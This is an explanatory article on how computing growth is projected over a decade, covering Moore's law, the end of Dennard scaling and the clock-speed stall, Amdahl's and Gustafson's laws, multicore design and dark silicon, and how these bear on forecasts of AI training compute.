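# Projecting computing growth over a decade: the speed of one core, total throughput, and forecasts of AI training compute

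## What is being projected, and the arithmetic of ten-year growth

A projection of computing growth estimates how much more arithmetic computers will do at a later date than they do today. Chip makers have planned around such projections since the 1960s. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and the total is called the model's training compute. People who forecast AI progress also rely on these projections, because the amount of training compute a developer can afford limits what it can build.

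Forecasters project computing growth in two ways. Some take a single growth rate, usually Moore's law, and extend it over ten years. Others calculate the total from the speed of one processing unit, the number of units on a chip, the number of chips working together and how long they run. For decades the two methods gave similar answers. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay series on the role of hardware in AI forecasts, Moore's law matched the speed of ordinary processors fairly well until about 2005, but processor speed then fell behind. The computation available to AI developers kept growing, so the two methods now give very different answers.

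### What Moore forecast

Gordon Moore, who directed research at the early chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, made a ten-year projection in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). His subject was cost. An integrated circuit is a piece of silicon that carries many components, chiefly transistors, the tiny switches that make up digital logic. Adding components to a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, so each component gets cheaper. But a more complex chip is also more likely to contain a flaw, and the maker has to throw flawed chips away. So at any given time, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component.

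In 1965 that number was about 50. Moore observed that it had been doubling roughly every year, saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years, and projected 65,000 components by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his line through only five points, for the years 1959 to 1964.

The forecast held up, and ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, broke the growth down by cause in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). Complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since the first planar transistor of 1959, which is sixteen doublings in sixteen years. Moore attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips and about 32 to finer lines. Those multiply to 640, leaving a factor of about 100, which he attributed to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning that engineers had learned to waste less of the chip's surface. He expected chips to keep growing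 and lines to keep shrinking, but he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. The overall rate would therefore have to fall, perhaps to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

His numbers support this. A factor of 640 over sixteen years is a doubling about every 21 months, close to the two years he gave. By building his forecast from parts, he identified a slowdown that he would have missed by extending the old curve.

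The forecast got the date of the slowdown wrong. Moore (2003), in *Keynote Transcript*, recalled that he had expected about five more years of annual doubling because a very dense kind of memory chip was doing well in the laboratory. The new chips turned out to be prone to errors, and growth slowed almost at once. Assuming annual doubling for those five years would make the projected level nearly six times too high, even if the growth rate projected for later years was right.

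### House's eighteen months

The best-known version of Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months, appears in neither paper. It comes from David House, an Intel executive, and describes computer performance. *Moore on Moore*, an essay on the law's history, quotes Moore's explanation that the number of transistors was doubling every two years and the transistors were also getting faster, so performance should double in less than two years.

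House's figure of a doubling every 18 months is therefore the product of two growth rates, one for the number of transistors and one for their speed. A doubling of transistors every two years is growth of 41% a year, and a doubling of performance every 18 months is 59%. To make up the difference, transistor speed has to grow about 12% a year, which is a doubling every six years. That growth depended on Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power and so can switch faster. The rule held until about 2004 to 2006. House's figure is also correct only if twice the transistors do twice the work, which is a large assumption for a program that runs one step after another.

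House's forecast of a doubling every 18 months did quite well for a while. Moore's plot of Intel processors, from the first microprocessor in 1971 to the models of 2003, showed performance growing about 50% a year, or doubling roughly every 20 months. Kanellos (2003), in *Moore's Law to rule for another decade*, reported Moore's speech for the news site CNET and judged that House had come close. Over ten years, though, doubling every 18 months gives a factor of 102, while doubling every 20 months gives 64. Moore also said he saw no sign of the curve slowing down, but growth in the speed of a single processor core slowed about two years later.

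By then, people had long since extended the name "Moore's law" from transistor counts to speed. According to Mollick's (2006) history of the law, microprocessors hold fewer transistors for their area than memory chips do, so they looked poor on a chart of density, and people often charted them by speed instead. Even in years of rapid progress, speed can rise without an increase in transistor count. Intel's 486 processor ran 20 million instructions per second in 1989, and improved versions with the same number of transistors reached 27 million in 1990 and 41 million in 1991.

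People still confuse Moore's law, which is about transistor counts, with growth in processing power. Chemeketa Community College's *Moore’s Law*, a computing textbook, gives Moore's statement about transistors correctly but then applies the name to processing power that doubles every year and a half. Intel's *Press Kit* describes the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". Moore himself protested, "I never said 18 months." The confusion matters for AI because people often cite the law as a reason to expect machines with general intelligence, according to the entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of that forecasting takes place.

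A forecast of AI hardware based on Moore's law alone can as easily be too low as too high. Designers can use extra transistors for more memory, more processing units or better ones, and *Transformative AI and Compute* stresses that none of these has to make a given program faster. But when AI researchers moved from general-purpose processors to graphics chips, they gained far more speed than the growth in transistors would suggest.

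### The units

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model. One operation is one FLOP. Hardware speed is measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. Some papers use "FLOPS" for both, so the reader has to work out which meaning applies.

A core is a processing unit that runs its own stream of instructions. Its clock speed is the number of cycles it runs per second, usually given in gigahertz (billions of cycles per second). Clock speed times the number of instructions the core completes per cycle gives per-core performance, which is how fast one core finishes a program that can't be split among cores. Total throughput is the number of operations per second that all cores, or all chips, complete together.

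Training a neural network depends mostly on total throughput, because the work consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and separate units can compute the parts of each product independently. Developers therefore train on accelerators, chips for highly parallel arithmetic, such as Google's TPU or the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for drawing images. A company's computing capacity can be measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would supply it. GPU makers use the word "core" for a single arithmetic unit, so the core count on a GPU's data sheet is not comparable with that of an ordinary processor.

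Every speed figure is for a particular number format, which uses 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits to represent each number. Operations on fewer bits need less circuitry and move less data, so a chip can do more of them per second. An 8-bit addition counts as one FLOP, the same as a 32-bit addition, although it is much less precise. A chart of chip speeds that switches to a format with fewer bits partway through will show a jump caused mostly by the switch rather than by better transistors.

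Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Ajeya Cotra assumed about one third in her 2020 draft report on AI timelines, which *Transformative AI and Compute* examines in detail.

### Two ways to break down the same total

The physical breakdown follows the machinery:

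> training compute = clock speed × operations per cycle per core × cores per chip × chips × seconds × utilization

The economic breakdown follows the money:

> training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

A hypothetical chip has 100 cores, each running at 2 gigahertz and completing 4,000 floating-point operations per cycle. Its peak speed is 2 billion × 4,000 × 100, or 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s. If a developer runs 10,000 of these chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilization, the training compute is about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

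If the developer rents each chip for $2 an hour, the run's 24 million chip-hours cost $48 million. At 40% utilization, one chip completes about 1.15 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so a dollar buys half that, about 5.8 × 10^17. Multiplying that by the $48 million cost again gives 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The totals have to agree, because both breakdowns describe one run. The link between them is the price of keeping one chip running for one second:

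> chips × seconds = dollars spent ÷ price per chip-second
>
> FLOP per dollar = peak speed of one chip × utilization ÷ price per chip-second

When the right-hand sides are multiplied, the price cancels. FLOP per dollar therefore already includes clock speed, operations per cycle, cores per chip and utilization, and the budget includes the number of chips and the length of the run.

A forecaster therefore must not carry a factor from one breakdown into the other. Suppose that chips become 20 times faster over a decade and rent for the same price. This improvement appears as a 20-fold rise in chip speed in the physical breakdown and as a 20-fold rise in FLOP per dollar in the economic one. Either way, the same budget buys 20 times the training compute. Multiplying the two factors gives 400, which counts one improvement twice. Multiplying budget growth by growth in the number of chips is the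 same mistake, because at a constant price, ten times the money pays for ten times the chips.

The economic breakdown captures falling prices, which the physical breakdown into clock speeds and core counts reflects only as a larger number of chips. FLOP per dollar can rise because chips get faster at the same price or because the same chips get cheaper. *Transformative AI and Compute* expects hardware to "first get better and then get cheaper".

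Two related quantities differ from these. The first, price-performance, is the hardware speed, in FLOP/s, that a dollar buys. To convert it to FLOP per dollar, a forecaster has to multiply by the seconds a chip spends in service and by utilization, then allow for electricity and other running costs. The second, algorithmic progress, is the improvement in what an AI system gets out of each operation. Cotra's model also includes it. It does not change the number of operations the chips carry out, so it belongs in a forecast of "effective compute", which adjusts that number for better methods.

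### From a doubling time to a decade

If a quantity doubles every T years, it doubles 10/T times in ten years and grows by a factor of 2^(10/T). If it grows by a fraction g each year, the ten-year factor is (1 + g)^10. The table applies these formulas to five rates that come up in arguments about computing.

| What grows at about this rate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
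|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of one core, in recent years | 20 years | 3.5% | 1.4x |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 2.3 years | 35% | 20x |
| Transistors per chip (Moore, 1975) | 2 years | 41% | 32x |
| Processor performance (House) | 18 months | 59% | 102x |
| Training compute of the largest AI models | about 5 months | 5x | 9.8 million x |

Small differences in the annual growth rate become large over a decade. The rates in the second and third rows, 35% and 41%, would be hard to tell apart on a chart of two or three years' data, but after ten years the higher rate gives a result more than 50% larger. Around these rates, each extra percentage point of annual growth adds about 7% to the ten-year total. House's doubling time of 18 months and Moore's of two years give results that differ by about 25% after two years, a factor of three after ten years and a factor of ten after twenty.

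When growth is fast, rounding the annual rate can greatly change a ten-year projection. Growth of 4x a year multiplies the starting value by about 1.05 million over a decade, while 5x a year multiplies it by about 9.8 million. An analyst who is unsure whether last year's growth was fourfold or fivefold is therefore unsure of the ten-year result by a factor of about nine, which is larger than the gap between Moore's and House's projections.

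An annual growth percentage can be ambiguous. Mollick fitted a curve to memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and reported an improvement of 31% a year, or a doubling about every 26 months. These figures agree only if the 31% compounds continuously. With ordinary year-on-year growth, 31% gives a doubling time of about 31 months. Over ten years, continuous compounding gives a factor of roughly 25, and year-on-year growth gives 15. A doubling time is safer to quote because it avoids this ambiguity.

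The last row of the table gives the growth of total training compute, which includes larger budgets and longer runs as well as better chips. Extending it for ten years means assuming that developers can keep raising their spending at roughly the recent pace. The other rows each describe a single ingredient, and extending any one of them alone means assuming that nothing else changes. The factors range from 1.4 to 9.8 million, so averaging them would not make sense, and a forecast of training compute has to choose which rate to use.

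## Why one core stopped getting much faster

Until the early 2000s, a program that ran on a single core got much faster with almost every new processor, without changes to its code. Per-core performance is the product of clock speed and instructions per cycle, and both were rising. Then clock speed stalled because chips were getting too hot, and gains in instructions per cycle became harder to achieve.

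### Power, voltage and heat

The transistors on a processor form logic gates, small circuits that compute simple functions such as AND and NOT. Most processor designers had moved by the mid-1980s to a technology called CMOS, in which a gate draws power mainly when its output switches between 0 and 1. Each switch charges or discharges the wires attached to the gate. The power that goes into switching is

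> P = C × V² × f

where C is capacitance (how much charge the switching parts hold per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. All of this power ends up as heat.

Every two or three years, chip makers move to a new manufacturing process with smaller features. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out what happens if the voltage shrinks along with the dimensions. *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a US National Research Council report on the slowdown in single-core speed gains, reprints their rules and gives 1.4 as the typical scaling factor for one generation.

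If a transistor's length and width both shrink by a factor of 1.4, its area halves, so twice as many fit on the same chip. The wires get shorter, which cuts the capacitance of each gate by a factor of 1.4. Lowering the voltage V by the same factor halves V². The gates also switch 1.4 times faster, so the clock speed can rise by that factor. The power of one transistor is then (1/1.4) × (1/2) × 1.4, or half of what it was. With twice as many transistors in the same area, the power per area stays constant. Each generation therefore gave designers twice the transistors and a 40% faster clock without producing more heat.

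Smaller transistors can run faster without producing more heat per unit area only if the supply voltage keeps falling, and leakage current eventually prevented that. A transistor switches by raising and lowering an energy barrier that holds back the current. Some electrons always have enough thermal energy to get over the barrier, so a little current flows even when the transistor is off. To keep a transistor fast at a lower supply voltage, designers must also lower the barrier, which increases the leakage exponentially. Shrinking the transistor doesn't prevent this, because the spread of electron energies depends on temperature, not transistor size.

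The table shows how the heat from a given area of chip changes over one chip generation. The first column of factors follows the calculation in the National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012), and the other two differ from it only in voltage and clock speed.

| Factor | Dennard's rules | Voltage fixed, clock rising | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
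| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance per transistor | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Voltage squared | ÷ 2 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | unchanged |
| **Power per area** | **unchanged** | **× 2** | **× 1.4** |

With the voltage fixed and the clock still rising, power per area doubles every generation. A 100-watt chip would give off 200 watts after one generation and 3,200 watts after five generations, or roughly ten years. The practical limit for air cooling is about 130 watts, according to the National Research Council.

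Holding the clock speed constant doesn't fully solve the problem, since twice the transistors still need 1.4 times the power. Keckler (2011), in a conference talk for the chip maker Nvidia, compared how much more a chip could do on the same power with each generation. Under Dennard's rules, each generation could do 2.8 times as much as the last, with twice the transistors, each 1.4 times as fast. After those rules stopped holding, the gain fell to 1.4 times.

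If a designer shrank a core to half its area without changing its design or voltage, it could run 1.4 times faster on the same total power, but it would produce twice as much heat per unit area.

### The clock-speed record

TU Wien's *CPU clock speed* lists the fastest clock each processor design reached on each manufacturing process. A process is named after its feature size in nanometres, and Intel introduced a new one about every two years, starting the 350-nanometre process in late 1995. Intel's Pentium II and III reached 300 MHz on that process, 600 MHz at 250 nanometres and 1.1 GHz at 180. The Pentium 4, a later design, reached 2.0 GHz at 180 nanometres and 3.5 GHz at 130. Its top clock speed then rose only 10% at 90 nanometres, to 3.8 GHz, and did not rise at 65.

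When clock speed was growing quickly, it doubled every generation, although Dennard's rules account for a factor of only 1.4. Much of the difference came from pipelining. A pipelined core splits the work on each instruction into stages and works on several instructions at once, like an assembly line. If each stage does less, the clock can run faster. Intel's 80386 of 1985 had two stages, and the last major version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30. At the end of the 1980s, a clock cycle lasted 60 to 90 gate delays, where a gate delay is the time a basic gate takes to switch. By 2003 and 2004, it lasted 12 to 25, according to the National Research Council.

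*CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012) compiled specifications for 790 processors from 17 manufacturers, going back to 1971. It estimated that if clock speeds had risen only as fast as gate speeds, processors in 2012 would have run at around 500 MHz.

The data also show that chip makers never followed Dennard's voltage rule exactly. Voltage stayed at 5 volts until features had shrunk to about 600 nanometres, because other common chips of the time used the same voltage. It then fell roughly in proportion to the square root of feature size until the 130-nanometre process, and more slowly after that. Chips were therefore departing from the rule long before 2004, when the usual account says it broke. Power per area was already rising, but designers could tolerate this because early chips ran cool; in the early 1980s, a processor that drew 7 watts was considered hot.

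From the 80386 to a Pentium 4, features shrank 16-fold, voltage fell about fourfold and clock speed rose 200-fold. According to the power equation, these changes should have raised power per area by 16 × 200 ÷ 4², or 200-fold. Danowitz and colleagues found that it rose only about 32-fold, because engineers had learned to save power in other ways, such as stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip. Those savings had stopped growing by the time of the study.

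In 2004 Intel cancelled its projects for faster single-core processors and turned to chips with several cores. Rupp's *48 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* (2020), a widely used chart, plots transistor counts, single-thread performance, clock speed, power and core counts for processors from 1971 to 2019. Clock speed and power both flatten in the mid-2000s, while transistor counts keep climbing. Shape of Code, a blog that analyses software and hardware data, uses other data and puts the end of the rise in clock speed somewhat later, around 2010. It also notes that clock speed charts usually rely on vendors' announcements of their fastest products.

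Processors today typically run at 3 to 4 GHz under sustained load and briefly go higher, often only when the other cores are idle. The fastest desktop chips peak at about 6 GHz, up from the 3.8 GHz that Intel's Pentium 4 reached in 2004. That is growth of about 2% a year, compared with about 40% a year in the late 1990s. The 2% figure overstates the growth in sustained speed, because the Pentium 4 could hold its top speed continuously.

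### Instructions per cycle

A core can complete several instructions in one cycle if they don't depend on each other's results. Designers call this instruction-level parallelism. To use it, a core looks ahead in the program, picks out instructions that are ready and runs them out of order. Finding enough independent instructions in a program written as a single sequence is difficult and takes a lot of circuitry.

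Intel's engineers had a rule of thumb, known as Pollack's rule, that a core's performance rises with the square root of its complexity, so doubling the transistors makes the core only 40% to 50% faster. Danowitz and colleagues adjusted their data for better manufacturing and found that a core with twice the transistors was only about 29% faster.

The core's need to guess is one reason for the poor returns. About a quarter of a typical program's instructions are branches, where the program can continue in one of two ways depending on an earlier result. Waiting for each result would leave the core idle, so it guesses and carries on. With 60 instructions in progress, about 15 are branches. If the core guesses each one correctly 95% of the time, it gets all 15 right less than half the time. Getting them all right 90% of the time requires 99.3% accuracy on each guess. After a wrong guess, the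 core has to throw away the work that followed, wasting the energy spent on it.

Another reason is that the delay in fetching data from main memory has shrunk much less than processor speed has grown. If a program spends half its time waiting for memory, doubling the speed of the core makes the program only a third faster. Designers compensated with caches, small fast memories on the chip that hold recently used data. But quadrupling a cache's size only halves the share of requests that miss it. Danowitz and colleagues assume that a cache has to grow fourfold each time the clock speed doubles to keep the share of time spent waiting constant.

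These features also use more energy. According to Intel design data cited by the National Research Council, a Pentium 4 would be about 6 times faster than the much simpler 486 if both were built on the same manufacturing process, but it would draw 23 times the power. Each instruction would therefore take about 4 times the energy. While Dennard scaling lasted, better transistors offset much of this increase. Once power was the limit, designers could make a core faster only by reducing the energy used per instruction.

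For some years after clock speed stalled, designers found ways to raise instructions per cycle quickly. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes the usual test of per-core performance, which times a computer running a fixed set of real programs. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) compiled adjusted SPEC scores for individual chips. A 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 scored 8.1 in February 2004. Two years later, an Intel Core 2 Duo scored 11.4 at only 1.87 GHz, which is 2.4 times as much work per cycle. By June 2011, a 2.9 GHz Intel chip scored 31.7, doing more than four times as much work per cycle as the Pentium 4 at a 9% lower clock speed.

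Part of this was probably a one-time recovery. The Pentium 4 did less work per cycle in order to reach its high clock speed, and its successors went back to shorter pipelines that do more in each stage. Bigger caches and memory controllers built into the processor chip also helped.

Some of the gain in SPEC scores comes from better compilers (the software that translates programs into instructions) rather than from faster cores. Libquantum, one of the SPEC programs, spends most of its time in a single loop, and Danowitz and colleagues report that better compilers raised its score 18-fold on unchanged hardware. Many published scores also come from runs in which the compiler automatically spread the work over several cores. Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* (2018) attributes the recent gains in single-thread scores mainly to compilers.

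### Growth by period, and whether 3.5% still holds

John Hennessy and David Patterson's *Computer Architecture*, the standard textbook on processor design, divides the history of SPEC scores into periods. The figures up to the 3.5% row come from the sixth edition, as reproduced in Florida State University's lecture slides *Concepts Introduced in Chapter 1*. The last row comes from the seventh edition. The doubling times and ten-year factors follow from the annual rates.

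| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1986 | 22% | 3.5 years | 7x |
| 1986 to 2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | 66x |
| 2003 to 2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | 8x |
| 2011 to 2015 | under 12% | over 6 years | under 3.1x |
| Since 2015 (sixth edition) | 3.5% | 20 years | 1.4x |
| Since 2015 (seventh edition) | 9% | 8 years | 2.4x |

The scores in *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* agree well with the second and third periods. They rose 28-fold from 1996 to 2004, which is 52% a year, and then about 20% a year until 2011. The table is for programs that work mostly with whole numbers. Annual growth for floating-point programs was one or two percentage points higher in each period.

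People still often quote the 3.5% figure, but Hennessy and Patterson have withdrawn it. When they prepared the sixth edition of *Computer Architecture*, SPEC had just released a new version of its test, and there were too few results to plot. The seventh edition (Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis, 2025) uses several more years of data and raises the rate since 2015 to 9% a year. At that rate a core becomes 2.4 times faster over a decade instead of 1.4 times, so forecasts built on the old figure need revising.

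Even so, 9% probably overstates the growth of a single core. The book's opening chapter, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), cautions that the fastest scores since 2007 come from runs with automatic parallelization turned on. The chips in the new chart typically have up to eight cores, while those in the old one usually had four, so a program that the compiler can split across cores speeds up more than before. Shape of Code's *cpu frequency not relevant to spec benchmark performance* (2025) points out that even when only one core is working, it gets memory bandwidth that it would normally have to share, which can raise its score.

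Clock speed accounts for about a third of the 9% annual growth. The chart's Intel chips from around 2015 peak at 4.2 GHz and its newest ones at 5.1 GHz, a rise of roughly 3% a year. The rest comes from more work per cycle, better compilers and help from other cores, which the scores don't separate. For a ten-year projection of one core's speed, a reasonable range is 3.5% to 9% a year, which compounds to a factor of 1.4 to 2.4. The new chart ends in 2022, so even using 9% for the years up to 2026 is an extrapolation.

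### Forecasts before and after the break

Shortly before the break, people in the chip industry expected processors to reach 10 GHz, which was plausible given past growth. The Pentium 4 ran at 3.5 GHz on a 130-nanometre process. If clock speed had doubled with each new process, Intel would have reached 7 GHz at 90 nanometres and 14 GHz at 65, but the actual chips stopped at 3.8 GHz.

The power equation would have been a useful check. If a processor gives off 100 watts at 3.8 GHz, the same chip would give off about 260 watts at 10 GHz, even with no increase in voltage. That is twice the limit for air cooling. Moving to the next manufacturing process, which cuts capacitance 1.4-fold, would lower the power only to about 190 watts.

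*Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart from a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, later presented some of these forecasts as data. The chart runs from 1976 to 2016. Its source note lists "data" for 2001 to 2016, but those numbers come from the 2002 edition of the semiconductor industry's roadmap. Nearly all of them were therefore projections, and the smooth exponential in the second half of the chart shows what the industry hoped for just before growth stopped.

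In 2011, the National Research Council concluded that the slowdown would last. It estimated that single-processor performance had grown about 100-fold per decade before 2004 and would grow only about twofold per decade afterwards. It called the shortfall from the old trend an "expectation gap" and put it at a factor of 10 in 2010 and 100 by 2020.

The council's chart used clock speed to stand for performance, but its forecast of a twofold gain per decade didn't fit either one. It was too high for clock speed, which has risen less than 60% in two decades on the best chips, and too low for how fast programs run, since SPEC scores nearly quadrupled between 2004 and 2011 alone. The council was about right on the size of the gap between the old growth trend and the slower one, which it put at a factor of 100. The textbook's growth rates give a tenfold gain from 2004 to 2020, compared with about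 800-fold if growth had continued at 52% a year, so the gap was a factor of about 80.

The council saw parallel systems, in which many processors share the work, as the only way to keep computing performance growing, but it was not confident that this would succeed. Most programmers still wrote programs as a single sequence of steps, and the council found no convincing general method for writing parallel ones. It also expected power to limit parallel systems within a decade. Replacing one complex core with several simple ones saves energy at first, but at some point simplifying the cores further reduces performance more than it reduces power use.

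## How far more cores make up for slower growth per core

In 2005, Intel and AMD began selling ordinary processors with two cores on one chip. Under Pollack's rule, doubling the transistors in a single core makes it only about 40% faster, but using the extra transistors for a second core can double the chip's total throughput.

Two cores can also do more work than one on the same power. Suppose a designer replaces one core with two and runs both at 80% of the old clock speed and voltage. Power varies with the square of the voltage times the clock speed, so each core draws 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about half, of the old core's power. Together they use about the same power as before and can do 1.6 times the work.

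The chip only delivers that gain if both cores have work to do. Programmers have to divide a program into threads, which are sequences of instructions that can run at the same time, and make sure that no thread uses a result before another has produced it. A web server is easy to divide because it handles requests from thousands of people, and each request can go to a different core. But in some stages of video decompression, each value depends on the one before it, so a second core doesn't speed up the work, even if it raises the chip's total throughput.

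### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the classic argument against relying on many processors. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions in real workloads managed data, and that these seemed to have to run in sequence. He thought a specialised system might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its original size. If 20% of the work stays serial, a computer that finishes everything else instantly is only five times faster. Amdahl put the limit on the speedup at five to seven times.

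His paper has no equation, but other people later wrote the argument as one, now called Amdahl's law:

> speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

Here N is the number of cores and s is the serial share, the fraction of the single-core running time that can't be split.

Suppose a program takes 100 minutes on one core, and 5 of those minutes are serial work that can't be split across cores. On 18 cores, the other 95 minutes of work take 5.3 minutes, so the program finishes in 10.3 minutes and the speed-up is 9.7x. On 192 cores, the parallel work takes half a minute, but the serial work still takes 5 minutes. The speed-up is 18.2x, less than twice the speed-up on 18 cores, with nearly eleven times as many cores.

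| Serial share | Speed-up on 18 cores | Speed-up on 192 cores | Gain from the extra cores | Limit with unlimited cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.4x | 3.9x | 1.1x | 4x |
| 5% | 9.7x | 18.2x | 1.9x | 20x |
| 1% | 15.4x | 66x | 4.3x | 100x |
| 0.1% | 17.7x | 161x | 9.1x | 1,000x |
| None | 18x | 192x | 10.7x | none |

Multiplying the speed of a core by the number of cores therefore overestimates how much faster a partly serial program will run in ten years. If cores become twice as fast over a decade and their number rises from 18 to 192, a program with a 5% serial share runs 3.7 times faster, compared with 21 times for a program with no serial part.

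Amdahl also argued from cost. He estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver 1.8 times the performance, whereas a single computer at twice the price delivered about four times the performance, according to the best statistical fit at the time. By 2005, extra transistors in one core brought much smaller returns, so buying more processors had become the cheaper way to add throughput, although the limit set by serial work was unchanged.

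### Gustafson's reply

Amdahl's law assumes that the size of the problem is fixed. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that this is almost never the case outside academic research. When people get a more powerful computer, they run a finer or longer simulation and wait about as long as before.

Gustafson worked at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, which had a computer with 1,024 processors. Three physics simulations on it achieved speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021, although serial work made up 0.4% to 0.8% of the time. Putting those percentages into Amdahl's formula gives only about 110 to 200. The simulations did better because their parallel part grew in proportion to the number of processors, while the time for loading the program, input and output, and other serial work stayed about the same. Gustafson's formula, which he credited to his colleague E.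 Barsis, is

> scaled speed-up = N − (N − 1) × s′

where s′ is the serial share of the running time on the parallel computer. With a share of 5%, going from 18 to 192 cores raises the scaled speed-up from 17 to 182.

The two formulas are consistent. Gustafson measured the serial share while 1,024 processors were working, whereas Amdahl's s is the serial share of a run on a single processor. One processor would have needed about a thousand times as long for the parallel part of the enlarged simulation, so the same serial work would have taken up less than 0.001% of its time. With that figure, Amdahl's formula also gives a speed-up of just over 1,000. Amdahl assumed that the user wants the same answer sooner, while Gustafson assumed that the user wants a bigger answer in the same time.

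Training a neural network involves both cases. In each training step, the chips run a batch of examples through the model, calculate how to adjust its numbers, and apply the adjustment. The next step needs the adjusted model, so the steps must run in order, and only the arithmetic inside a step can be split among chips.

Developers have mostly used additional chips to train larger models on more data, in runs that still last weeks or months. This is Gustafson's case, so a forecast of training compute can include nearly all of the added chips, provided it is adjusted for utilization.

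Amdahl's law applies when a developer wants to finish a given training run sooner. More chips can shorten each step, and larger batches can reduce the number of steps, but beyond some size a larger batch saves few steps. The remaining steps still have to run in order, however many chips the developer uses.

### Large cores and small cores

A chip designer also has to decide how big each core should be. *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2007) analyzes this choice with a deliberately simple model. A chip has room for a fixed number of small cores, and the designer can merge the resources of several into a larger one. By Pollack's rule, a core with r times the resources runs √r times as fast.

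Suppose the chip has room for 256 small cores and 97.5% of the program can run in parallel. With 256 small cores, the program runs 35 times as fast as it would on one. The serial 2.5% then takes up 87% of the running time, and 255 cores sit idle during it. Larger cores shorten the serial part. If all cores must be the same size, the best choice is about 39 cores, each 2.6 times as fast as a small one, which run the program 51 times as fast as one small core would.

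Mixing sizes works much better. One large core that takes up a quarter of the chip is eight times as fast as a small one and leaves room for 192 small cores. The large core runs the serial part, all the cores share the parallel part, and the speed-up is 125x. The large core uses 64 times the resources of a small one for only eight times the speed, but the chip as a whole is faster because the other cores spend less time waiting for the serial part to finish.

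The model also covers an ideal chip that could join all its resources into one fast core for the serial part and then separate them again, which would give a speed-up of 186x. Nobody knows how to build this chip. The mixed chip has practical problems too, such as deciding which core should run each task.

All these figures assume a fixed problem size. Sun and Chen (2010), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's law in the multicore era*, called the analysis pessimistic for that reason. If the problem grows with the chip, the serial share of the work shrinks and many small cores look better.

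In *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, Hill and Marty (2017) checked their predictions from a decade earlier. Intel's server chips had gone from two cores to 28 in that time. Laptop core counts grew much less, with a MacBook Pro going from two cores in 2006 to four in 2017. A projection of core counts therefore has to specify the kind of computer, since a server handling thousands of separate requests can use cores that would mostly sit idle in a laptop.

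Phone chips had adopted the mix of large and small cores, mainly to save battery power. Hill and Marty thought the closest match to their mixed design was a chip that combined a few ordinary cores with a graphics processor. They admitted they had underestimated the spread of such specialised accelerators and the consequences of losing Dennard scaling.

### Dark silicon

After Dennard scaling ended, the number of transistors on a chip grew faster than the power per transistor fell. Hardavellas (2012), in *The Rise and Fall of Dark Silicon*, noted that transistor counts had risen tenfold in a decade while supply voltage had dropped only 30%. If power stays limited, a chip may eventually hold more cores than it can run at once. Engineers use the term "dark silicon" for the part that has to stay switched off.

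Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, estimated how large that part would become. They combined three models:

- The transistor model projected speed and power for each manufacturing process from 45 down to 8 nanometres. One version used the semiconductor industry's roadmap, and a more cautious one used estimates by Shekhar Borkar.
- The core model used data on real processors to find the least power and the smallest area that a core needs for a given speed.
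- The chip model added cores until it ran out of power or area, or until doubling their number improved performance by less than 10%.

The cores were limited to a total of 125 watts and 111 square millimetres, the same power and area that the four cores of a leading Intel chip used on the 45-nanometre process. The team used 12 programs from a standard collection of parallel applications. Between 75% and 99.99% of the work in each could run in parallel.

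With the industry roadmap's transistor projections, the model predicted that 21% of the core area would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8. Doubling speed in each of five generations would have made chips 32 times faster. The predicted average speed-up was 7.9x with the roadmap's projections and 3.7x with the cautious ones, even with the best chip design chosen for each program.

Limited parallelism, as well as power, held back the gains. When the team raised the power budget to as much as 500 watts, eight of the 12 programs still gained no more than tenfold, because they couldn't use more cores. Much of the dark area in the model was therefore unused because extra cores would have had too little work. In a test where power was the only limit and 99% of the work was parallel, the typical speed-up reached about 15x with the roadmap's transistor projections and 6.3x with the cautious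 ones.

The roadmap was far too optimistic about clock speed. Under it, a 3.06 GHz Intel core would have run at 11.78 GHz at 8 nanometres. The cautious version, which Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues trusted more, had clock speeds rising 34% over the five generations, much closer to what happened.

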